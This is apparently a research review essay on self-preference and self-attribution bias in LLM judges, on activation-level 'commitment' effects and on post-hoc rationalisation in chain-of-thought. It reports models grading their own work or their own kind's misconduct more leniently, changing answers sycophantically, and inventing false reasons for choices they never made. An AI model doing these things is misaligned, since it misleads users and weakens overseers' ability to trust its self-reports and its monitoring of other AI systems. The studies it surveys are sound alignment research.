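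Much of the early work did not solve this problem. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued the same year that model judges favour text whose words they find easy to predict. A model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict, but a similar model's writing might be too.

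One remedy is to compare the judge's score with an independent estimate of quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 and another model's answers 6. If a trusted panel gives those same answers 7.5 and 6, the apparent bias falls from two points to half a point. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, subtracting what it calls gold judgments from the scores a judge gives its own responses, so the result depends on how accurate the gold judgments are. It also investigates writing style and the data used in the later stages of training as influences on the remaining bias.

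Other researchers reached similar conclusions about the early measurements, including in two studies described by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but that much of this preference was deserved. Roytburg and colleagues (2026) attributed roughly 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty. On hard questions, a judge may pick its own bad answer simply because it can't tell which answer is better.

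Chae and colleagues tried to remove the problem by giving judges only text that no model had written. Ten models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. Every ingredient was a ready-made sentence, so a selection could show a model's taste but not its prose style. The tastes were distinct enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

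The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told who had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than the others. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap (4.88 against 3.79), but nearly every other model also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model rated their own selections significantly lower than the rest.

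The researchers next adjusted for how harsh each judge was and how good each model's selections were. With all ten judges, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 points (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given almost everything similar scores. Excluding them makes sense, because a judge that gives everything the same score can seem to favour its own selections if other judges consider those selections poor. The researchers also found no significant self-preference on average when they kept all ten judges but allowed the bias to differ between them.

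Although the average bias was near zero, individual judges' biases in that alternative analysis typically differed from the average by about half a point, so some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down. The experiment is good evidence that models don't generally favour their own choices when nobody labels those choices as theirs. It is weaker evidence about essays or code, because it removed the wording and style by which a judge might recognise or prefer its own prose.

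### What a label does to a grade

The results changed when Chae and colleagues told the judges whose selection they were grading. For each judge, they made 40 pairs, matching one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had scored almost equally in the first experiment. Each model had only 30 selections, so some appeared in more than one pair. The judge then scored each selection again, sometimes with the label "your own selection" and sometimes with a label crediting "another language model". Half of the labels were false.

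Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when the selections were labelled as their own. The true source had no detectable effect. Under the "own" label, the judges' real selections averaged 4.92 and other models' selections averaged 4.91. The labels named no model or company, which matters because names can affect scores by themselves. In an earlier study by Saraf and colleagues, judges from several companies gave higher scores to texts labelled as Claude's.

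Compared with the earlier unlabelled scores, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points on average across the ten judges, and the "another language model" label lowered them by about 0.28, which together account for the 0.43-point gap. Roughly two-thirds of the gap is therefore a penalty for other models' work. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised scores under the "own" label without significantly lowering them under the other label. GPT-5.5 lowered scores under the other label without significantly raising them under the "own" label, and six models did both. Human choice-supportive bias can also include a lower opinion of the rejected option, but these judges had not rejected anything. A general suspicion of AI-written work would explain the penalty just as well, and a third label crediting a human would help to test that.

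The researchers repeated the experiment with 85 pairs of research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no significant effect on expected effectiveness. If the label only led the judge to defend its own work, it would presumably not lower the feasibility score, so the label seems to change what the judge expects of a proposal as well as making the judge more favorable to it.

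### Leniency towards one's own actions

Developers sometimes have a model check whether an AI agent has done something harmful, so how a model judges its own conduct can matter more than how it judges its own prose. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that language models rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a related test. Anthropic had noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 rated transcripts more favourably when told that another instance of Claude had produced them, which could lead one copy of Claude to excuse another's misconduct. Anthropic therefore has its models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading a user or taking an unauthorised action, changing only whether it tells them that Claude or another company's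 model was responsible.

Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, but the bias was only 0.1 points out of ten. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports biases it calls marginal (below 0.2 points) for that model and Opus 4.6, a measurable bias for Claude Haiku 4.5, and one in between for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic seems to use "clear" for a bias it can distinguish from zero, so these descriptions don't show that Mythos 5.1 is more lenient than Mythos Preview.

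The label in these tests is also weaker than "yours", because it names the company's product and tells the model only that a related model produced the transcript. *The Quiet Bundling* found no meaningful loyalty of this kind in code review. Its researchers gave two coding agents, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality and randomly credited each piece to Claude, Codex, a human or nobody. Neither agent graded code higher for being credited to its own maker's agent. A judge may have less room to be generous about faults in code or plain misconduct in a transcript than about the originality of a story.

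### Why the author of an essay seemed not to matter

The essay experiments and Wang and Koch's experiments both included GPT-4o, so a difference between models can't explain why an essay's authorship seemed unimportant while the label on an answer mattered a great deal.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Cummins and colleagues did not test whether a user's essay moved GPT-4o's rating as far as its own essay did. Wang and Koch's results would look much the same if they had asked only whether there was a shift, because answers credited to another AI also had some influence, with GPT-4o adopting 17% of them. The effect of ownership appears only when that 17% is compared with the 91% for answers labelled as GPT-4o's own.

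The content of the text probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. A 600-word essay contains arguments and favourable facts, which can move a rating regardless of who wrote them. A planted "3" comes with no argument, so the model has little besides its source to judge it by. If ownership added only a little to the effect of an essay's arguments, a small experiment could easily miss it.

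The experiments also measured different things. Chae and colleagues had judges grade the labelled work, while Cummins and colleagues had GPT-4o rate Putin, the subject of the essay. A model could give an anti-Putin essay a higher grade for being its own, yet rate Putin no lower than it would after reading someone else's essay.

A direct test would give a model either a bare rating of Putin or a full essay ending with the same rating, and label it as the model's own or another writer's. If the essay's arguments hid the effect of ownership, the label should have a large effect when the model sees only the rating and a much smaller one when it sees the essay.

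## How an earlier answer changes the next one inside the network

Telling a model that an answer is its own can make it much more likely to repeat that answer, but experiments of this kind compare only the model's inputs and outputs. To study what happens in between, Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, edited the activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of 22 models. In every model, a single pattern in the activations accounted for most of the effect that one answer had on the next.

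The models came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Nineteen were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The other three were base models, which had learned only to continue text.

### Measuring the effect of one answer on another

Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each of four categories, which were activities, foods, animals and social groups. The categories had 30 entities each, including chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. Pairing the questions in every order for each of the 120 entities gave 3,600 pairs.

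In the main version, the instructions tell the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The first question might be "Is chess a sport?" Armstrong writes either Yes or No into the model's turn and then asks a second question, such as "Is chess physically demanding?" The two conversations differ by one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token.

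Armstrong calls this difference the coupling between the questions. It is the log-odds of Yes to the second question after a first answer of Yes, minus the same log-odds after a first answer of No. The log-odds of Yes are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Yes to the probability of No. Suppose the model has a 60% probability of calling chess physically demanding after Yes and a 40% probability after No. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, after Yes and ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.405, after No, so the coupling is about 0.81. A negative coupling would mean that a second Yes was less likely after a first Yes than after a first No.

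Log-odds exaggerate changes near certainty. If the probability of Yes is 99.9% in one case and 99% in the other, the coupling is 2.31, even though the model would almost always say Yes in both cases. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found that one of the models Armstrong tested, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was nearly certain of its answers for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. In about two-thirds of Armstrong's test pairs, the instruction-tuned models were at least 99% sure of the second answer when no question came before it. Still, the effect is large enough to change some answers, because the first answer changed the probability of a Yes to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

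In 15 of the 22 models, most pairs had a negative coupling, so the effect is not simple repetition. Some of these couplings are expected, since a person who calls a tomato a fruit is less likely to call it a vegetable.

### The commitment direction

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers before passing the list on. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, which is how a "Yes" early in a conversation can affect an answer several words later.

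Armstrong recorded the list at the first answer, once when the answer was Yes and once when it was No, and subtracted the No list from the Yes list. The result is the commitment direction for that question. If the lists had only three numbers, and they were (5, 2, 1) after Yes and (1, 2, 4) after No, the commitment direction would be (4, 0, −3). The similarity of two commitment directions is 1 if they point the same way, like parallel arrows, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

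If a Yes to "Is chess a sport?" changes a model's activations in much the same way as a Yes to "Is chess physically demanding?", we might expect the first Yes to make the second more likely. If the two changes are in opposite directions, the first Yes should make the second less likely. Armstrong found that the similarity of the changes did predict how the first answer affected the second, with rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models. Armstrong measured each change in a conversation that contained only one question, so the prediction used no data from asking the two questions together. Correlations of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after adjusting for the similarity of the questions and of the model's activations before it answered, so similar wording doesn't explain the result.

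The prediction was weakest when the model was least sure of its second answer, which is when an earlier answer could affect it most. The average correlation was 0.53 when the model was less than 90% sure and 0.75 when it was at least 99% sure. Armstrong tested the prediction on new entities but not on new questions, so the results for each model rest on only 120 combinations of questions.

### Removing the direction

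A direction that predicts an effect might be only a by-product of whatever causes it. To test this, Armstrong removed the direction and measured the coupling again:

1. Armstrong averaged the commitment directions of all the questions about half of the entities. This gave one shared direction for each layer, whatever the topic.
2. The next step was to find the layers in which later tokens pick up the first answer. Armstrong took the conversation with No and added the question's commitment direction at the answer token, in one layer at a time. In early layers, this changed the second answer to what it would have been after Yes. In late layers it usually did almost nothing, because the later tokens had already picked up the No.
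3. In the layers between those points, Armstrong measured how far each token's activations extended along the shared direction and replaced that amount with the average for ordinary Wikipedia text. Everything at right angles to the direction stayed the same.
4. Armstrong then measured the coupling for the other half of the entities.
5. As a control, Armstrong repeated the edit with a random direction.

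Let h be a token's list of activations, u the shared direction scaled to a length of one, and m the average of h·u over ordinary text. The edited list is h − (h·u − m)u. For example, if h = (5, 2), u = (1, 0) and m = 3, the edited list is (3, 2).

Removing the shared direction left at most 15% of the coupling in any model. When Armstrong separated the pairs by how sure the model was, the highest figure was 17%. At that level, a coupling of 0.81 would fall to about 0.14. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left between 75% and 106% of the coupling.

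The random-direction control shows that not just any edit would work, but it is a weak control because a direction picked at random from thousands is unlikely to carry much information about anything. A stronger control would remove a direction that the model uses for some other purpose.

The edit may also erase the model's record of its first answer, because the commitment direction is defined as the difference between having Yes and having No in the conversation. A person who forgot her first answer would stop being influenced by it too, whether or not she had been defending it. Armstrong could have tested this by asking the edited model to repeat its first answer. If it still could, the edit would have removed the answer's influence without erasing the record of it.

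### Side effects of the edit

Armstrong checked whether the edit damaged the models in other ways. Most of them predicted ordinary text only slightly worse after the edit. But Gemma-2-27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to 15 times its normal level, and its accuracy on MMLU fell by 23 percentage points. Most of the damage came from editing the first token of the text. Many models direct a large share of their attention to this token whatever it is, and seem to work poorly when its activations change. When Armstrong left the first token unedited, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B.

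The table shows results for some of the instruction-tuned models. The last two columns are for the edit that leaves the first token alone. The final column gives the share of answers that stayed on the same side when Armstrong asked each question by itself.

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Correlation of similarity with coupling | Coupling left after edit | Standalone answers unchanged |
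|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 0.43 | 7% | 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44% | 0.50 | 13% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 0.72 | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47% | 0.83 | 14% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 0.70 | 4% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 36% | 0.85 | 11% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47% | 0.79 | 0% | 94% |

In Qwen3-1.7B, the edit reversed 40% of the answers to questions asked on their own, with no earlier answer to stick to. As Armstrong acknowledges, the direction must carry part of the model's general leaning towards Yes or No. The name "commitment" is therefore somewhat too specific, at least for the models with large side effects.

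### Size, training and the system prompt

Similarity predicted coupling better in larger models, but the coupling was harder to trace to particular components. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, ten attention heads accounted for all of the coupling. In the two largest, with 70 and 72 billion weights, the top ten heads accounted for only 28% to 40%.

Instruction tuning changed how models responded to the direction. Armstrong added a fixed amount of it to conversations in which the first answer was No, which made the activations more like those after a Yes. In base Mistral-7B, this never made a second Yes less likely, but in the instruction-tuned version it did for 49% of questions. The figure rose from 21% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 14% in Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on the same base as Qwen3-4B, reached 96%. The comparison covers only three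 matched pairs, and the difference between 14% and 96% suggests that the details of instruction tuning matter more than whether a model has had it.

The assigned role also had a large effect on that release. When the system prompt, the developer's opening instruction, assigned the role of survey respondent, 12% of pairs had a positive coupling. With the role of helpful assistant, 81% did. The ten attention heads that mattered most under the survey prompt pushed the second answer the opposite way under the assistant prompt. In the other five models that Armstrong tested with both prompts, the heads that mattered most under the survey prompt mostly had the same effect under the assistant prompt.

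### Consistency or bias

An earlier answer should sometimes affect the next one. Suppose that 80% of adults who call most politicians honest also call them trustworthy, but only 10% of other adults do. A model that simulated these people perfectly would have a coupling of about 3.6 between the two questions, and removing it would make the simulation less accurate. Armstrong warns that removing the coupling may be undesirable in tasks that require consistency.

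Order affects people's answers too. Kang describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 68% of respondents called Al Gore honest and trustworthy when they were asked about him first, but only 60% did when they were asked about Bill Clinton first. Clinton's rating was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came after Gore. Respondents' view of the first politician may simply have influenced their view of the second, so they weren't necessarily defending their first answer.

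But good reasoning can't explain all of the coupling in Armstrong's models. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the coupling changed sign for roughly two-thirds of pairs or more between playing a survey respondent and playing an assistant. Whether sports tend to be physically demanding doesn't depend on which role a model is playing, so for many of those pairs the coupling must have been in the wrong direction in one of the roles.

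The survey results for that model look wrong even without the comparison. One-sixth of all pairs combine two favourable questions about a social group, such as whether most nurses are honest and whether they are competent. Only 12% of the model's couplings were positive, so some of these pairs almost certainly had negative ones. In those pairs, saying that a group had one good quality would have made the model less likely to say it had the other. That is poor reasoning but not self-justification, because someone defending a good opinion of nurses would be unlikely to lower it on the next question.

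To estimate how much of the coupling is bias, researchers would need to compare it with how strongly the same answers correlate in real people. Armstrong did not make that comparison.

### Whether the model's own answers are special

Armstrong always put the first answer in the model's own turn, so the experiment can't show whether a user's Yes would have had the same effect. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) provide some evidence in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that it might, at least in multiple-choice tests. They gave models several kinds of misleading cue, including a user's wrong guess, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option and a false claim that the model had already given a wrong answer. They then looked for attention heads that made models abandon correct answers, and reset those heads' outputs to their values without the cue.

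The same few attention heads were responsible for much of the effect of every kind of cue. When Gupta and colleagues chose eight heads without using any of the fake earlier answers, resetting those heads undid 98% of the errors that fake answers caused in Llama-3.1-8B and 60% in Gemma-2-9B. Resetting random sets of heads undid 1% to 6% on average. Gemma's figures for the other cues were also only 69% to 75%, so its lower figure for fake answers isn't evidence of a separate mechanism for its own answers. Each result is based on only 32 to 40 errors.

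These heads may have a more general function. Any cue that changes a model's answer must eventually affect the parts of the network that select an answer, so biases with different causes could share those parts. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separated the cause of a bias from the selection of an answer. It compared prompts containing a user's wrong opinion with prompts that swapped the letters of two options. Both changes alter the letter the model gives, but only the first involves an opinion.

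In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that mattered whether or not the user had stated an opinion were in layer 17 or later. A separate group in earlier layers mattered only when the user had stated an opinion, and disabling a few of them removed most of the undue agreement with little loss of accuracy. At least one of the eight Llama heads that Gupta and colleagues reset is in layer 18, among the general answer-selecting layers. Neither team tested the more informative question of whether a model's own earlier answer passes through the early heads that carry a user's opinion.

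To treat an answer differently because it was its own, a model would also need some internal sign that it had written the answer. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared identical text placed in the model's turn, the user's turn or the system prompt. In 13 of 25 models, the activations clearly distinguished the model's own turn from the other two. Seven of those 13 also identified the text as their own when asked. In the six models where Li and colleagues edited the activations, replacing a few directions in each layer stopped the model from recognising its own turn.

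A model's recognition of its own messages can depend on trivial formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's chat format puts an empty reasoning block in the model's turns. When Li and colleagues removed it, the probability that the model would claim its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10 if it answered immediately. If it could reason first, it still claimed 63% of them. Making the same edit to Armstrong's conversations would remove this sign of ownership but keep the Yes or No. If the coupling remained, it would not depend on the model treating the answer as its own.

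An irrelevant number in the prompt can influence a model's answer in a similar way. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces this effect and finds that its route through the network varies with model family and instruction tuning. The kind of variation Armstrong found is therefore not limited to the effect of a model's own earlier answers.

### Replies the model wrote itself

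Armstrong inserted the first answers, so the models had not chosen them. This avoids the flaw in Brehm's experiment, but it also means the models had no choice of their own to justify, and one of the two inserted answers was always the one the model was less likely to give.

In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B problems one piece at a time. The model replied after each piece, sometimes guessing at facts it didn't yet have. It solved 90.2% of maths problems when it received them whole but 65.9% when it received them in pieces. In cases where it had kept giving a wrong answer, hiding the guesses in its earlier replies moved it towards the correct one. Replacing those replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length also brought its predictions closer to those it made from the complete problem. The model's own guesses therefore seem to explain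 part of the drop, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether the same guesses would do as much harm in someone else's turn.

Copying may explain some of this influence. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, measured attention in models carrying out tasks over many turns. As a model wrote each word of a reply, it gave unusual weight to words at about the same position in its earlier replies. Its attention to those replies grew as the conversation lengthened, while its attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

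Periodically deleting older turns raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9. The deletions removed old feedback as well as the model's replies, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the replies, and the attention patterns are only correlational evidence. Still, a model that reuses the form of its last reply word by word could keep repeating a mistake without evaluating its earlier decision as correct.

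## Reasons given after the choice is made

When asked why it recommended one laptop over another, a language model will usually give a reason, such as longer battery life. Battery life may have led to the recommendation, or the model may have favoured that laptop anyway and mentioned the battery only because someone asked. A reason that is given after a choice but did not cause it is called a post-hoc rationalisation. Such a reason can still be true, since the laptop may well have the longer battery life.

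Researchers can test whether a reason produced a choice by changing the supposed cause. For example, a model might recommend one of two laptops because of its longer battery life. If researchers swap the two battery lives and the model still recommends the same laptop, now praising its screen, battery life probably didn't decide the choice. A closer reading of the original explanation would not have revealed this, because a good rationalisation looks just like a real reason.

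### A secret number that did not exist

Sometimes a model has made no earlier choice to explain. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". After a few more questions, the user asks for the number and the model answers "7". The model may not have picked 7 until then, although it is natural to assume that it picked the number at the start and remembered it.

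But a model's internal state depends on its weights and the text so far, and neither contains a 7. Suppose we play the game twice with identical text up to the last question, and the program picks only the final answer at random from the model's probabilities. One game might end with 7 and the other with 3. The games were identical until the program picked that last token, so the model can't have chosen 7 earlier in one and 3 earlier in the other. It may have leaned towards 7 all along, but if so, it did in both games.

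Shkolnikov uses the term deferred commitment for the error of treating a later report or explanation of a choice as proof that the choice or reason existed earlier. In one experiment, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B had to choose secretly from ten numbered options, and their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, they assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. The models could therefore retain a secret choice once it was in the context window.

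When the program picked an option at random and wrote it into the conversation, the models explained whichever option it had picked. When the prompt had supplied both a choice and a reason for it, they gave the supplied reason. A model can therefore report an earlier reason if there is a record of one, but its explanation alone doesn't show that there was an earlier reason.

The argument is strongest here because "DONE" carries no information. But a model that reasons in writing before it answers could choose a number in that text and look the number up later if the text stays in the context window.

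### When the answer settles

A language model writes its reasoning before its final answer, but the answer may be fixed before the reasoning ends. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated when this happens in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The model had to cross a grid drawn in text, collecting a key to open a locked door. At each step it reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down.

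The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, forced the model to pick a move immediately, and recorded the probability of each move. Over 1,276 decisions, the most probable move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the text first committed to a move. The most probable move had stopped changing before that point in all but one case, by a median of 523 tokens.

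The second half of the reasoning may still have affected the choice. The definition uses the last point at which the favourite changed, and the new favourite may have been only a weak one. A move might lead with a probability of 40% at the halfway point and reach 90% because of what the model wrote next. On average, the eventual move's probability rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter.

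Okcu and colleagues also showed that the text could still change the decision. They added a sentence saying that the second most probable move was correct. When the model's eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the added sentence always made the second move the most probable. It did this 62.5% of the time even when the eventual move had a probability of at least 0.95, whereas a neutral sentence changed the most probable move in only 9.6% of cases overall. A blunt assertion is probably more persuasive than most of what the model writes for itself, so the result shows that the reasoning can affect the choice but doesn't show how often it does.

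The delay was shorter on a much simpler task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had Qwen3-4B answer questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, in five lines ending with a verdict. The model's preference settled, with a probability of at least 88%, an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Someone adding up a bill also knows the total a moment before writing it down, so the early preference doesn't show that the written reasoning was unfaithful, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

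An answer settled before any reasoning is better evidence of rationalisation. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such answers in five Gemma and Qwen models. They used a simple classifier to predict each model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every eventual "yes" above every eventual "no", the classifier scored at least 0.98 on questions about historical anachronisms and social norms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction.

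Logical deduction was also the task where reasoning helped most, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. On anachronisms, the same model scored about 87% with or without reasoning. The models seem to have worked out an answer in writing when they needed to, and otherwise to have written reasons for an answer they already favoured.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the wrong answer while the model wrote. When this changed the answer, the reasoning often changed to support the new one. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a false statement about sport seem plausible. In other cases the model listed true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Inventing a fact to support an answer resembles self-justification, but the push was applied at every token, so it may have produced the false fact directly rather than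 an answer that the model then defended.

Misleading reasoning could change an answer even when the model had settled on it early. Replacing the reasoning with "..." changed no more than 20% of correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models barely needed their reasoning in those cases. But on the anachronisms task, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model.

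### Leaving out the real influence

Researchers can also plant a cause for a model's answer and see whether its reasoning mentions it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option, often a wrong one. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a tag marking the "correct" choice, or an answer planted in the model's own turn. They called the reasoning motivated if the model chose the hinted option but had given a different answer without the hint.

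The planted answer caused the most switching, even more than the expert's suggestion. We would expect this if models defend answers that appear to be their own, but the prompts also differed in wording. After the planted answer, the user asked the model to "explain your reasoning", while the other prompts asked it to think step by step. The request for an explanation may itself have encouraged the model to support the planted answer.

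Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained classifiers to detect motivated reasoning, using only responses that did not mention the hint. The classifiers used activations recorded before the model had written anything, yet they performed about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the full reasoning, so the text was evidently not a very good guide to what had influenced the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint does not prove rationalisation, because the hint can change how a model reasons without appearing in the text. Suppose a friend suggests that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and you then remember reading about its parliament. That memory may convince you, even if you never mention your friend. The paper uses causal mediation analysis to divide a hint's effect into the part that passes through the written reasoning and the part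 that bypasses it. An explanation is a rationalisation to the extent that the effect bypasses the written reasoning.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked models to explain their answers after they had changed them. Six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights answered a question and then saw a line such as "The answer is B" six times. The stated answer was wrong, and nothing indicated who had written it. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the user only asked them to double-check.

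The researchers then asked the models to justify their new answers and used GPT-4o-mini to sort 3,578 of these explanations into four types. Some came from other versions of the experiment, in which the prompt attributed the repeated wrong answer to numbered people or to a panel of experts. The table shows the percentage of each type for each stated source of the wrong answer.

| Type of explanation | Nobody | People | Experts |
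|---|---|---|---|
| Argued from the question's content | 95.0 | 86.3 | 76.4 |
| Cited people or a consensus | 2.9 | 12.1 | 22.5 |
| Acknowledged reconsidering | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Gave no reason | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When the prompt mentioned nobody, 2.9% of explanations still cited other people or a consensus. These reasons were clearly invented, but there can't have been many, perhaps 35 if each version supplied about a third of the explanations. Hu and Qu also describe the social reasons in the other two columns as invented. That claim is harder to accept, because those prompts did mention people or experts, and a model that cited them may have correctly identified what changed its answer.

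The 95% figure is more informative. The models nearly always argued for the wrong answer as if the question itself had led them there. But they had been asked to justify the answer, and such a request normally calls for arguments about the question. Asking "What made you change your answer?" would have tested more fairly whether they could report the cause. The researchers treat this part of their study as exploratory, and GPT-4o-mini agreed only moderately well with a human on how to sort 60 of the explanations.

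### Reasons for choices the model never made

A reason given for a choice that was never made must be a rationalisation. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped them. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had turned down, an effect called choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar test on fifteen models. Each model picked the better of two chatbot replies and explained why. The user then told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In an earlier trial, DeepSeek-V3 called a reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised the same reply as "focused, clear, and relevant" when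 told that this was the one it had chosen.

The models had an advantage over the people because their first answer was still in the context window. When Wu had the models first give only their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four models and fell in one, while six rejected nearly every false claim either way. Writing down a reason therefore helps some models keep their original choice, if only by making that choice harder to overlook. Some of the models that accepted the claim may simply have been going along with the user.

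*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025, describes an experiment on Claude models that went further by altering the model's internal activity. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind. They then wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model answered that it was an accident.

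The researchers then repeated the conversation, but added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the original sentence. This made the model more likely to accept "bread" as intentional, and it made up a reason for thinking of the word. In one case the reason was so strange that the model took it back. Adding the pattern after the planted word did not make the model accept it, and adding a random word's pattern beforehand worked less well than adding the matching one.

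The text was identical whether the model disowned the word or accepted it, so its answer must have also depended on its earlier activations. The researchers suggest that the model checks those activations for signs that it had planned the word. Alternatively, the added pattern may have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, so the model arrived at "bread" when it worked out afresh what it would have said. Either way, the reason the model gave was false, because the researchers had chosen the word.

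A model's denial can also be unreliable. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concepts to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model usually denied that anything had happened, although its intermediate layers showed signs of detecting the change. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported the change 39.9% of the time, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

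Models can also abandon a planted choice without disowning it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) planted text expressing preferences that contradicted a model's usual ones, such as a liking for blockbuster games in a model that consistently chose indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these texts as not its own, depending on where they were planted, and it never disowned a text it had written. When the planted text was a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference in another 28% of cases while still claiming the reply as its own. An odd writing style mainly affected whether models disowned the text, while an unusual preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual one.

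### Whether a rationale makes a position stick

If models defended their reasoning as people often do, writing a rationale for a position should make them less likely to give it up. Huang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* with 240 very short moral stories, such as one in which the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. They inserted a verdict into the model's turn, either as a single line or after a rationale the same model had written. The user then expressed fairly confident disagreement and asked for a final answer.

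Models sometimes change a verdict even when the user hasn't disagreed, so the researchers reran each conversation without the user's opinion and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed anyway. If a model changes 20% of its verdicts after disagreement and 5% without it, the effect of disagreement is 15 percentage points.

When the planted verdict was the one a model usually gave, adding a rationale reduced the effect of the user's disagreement by an average of 3.1 points across nine models (confidence interval 1.8 to 4.3). Four of the nine hardly responded to disagreement even without a rationale, which left little to reduce. In the other five, the average reduction was 6.3 points. The reduction was more than 5 points for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 became somewhat easier to sway. For Haiku and Luna, the reduction was smaller or unclear when the user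 said only "I don't think your answer is right."

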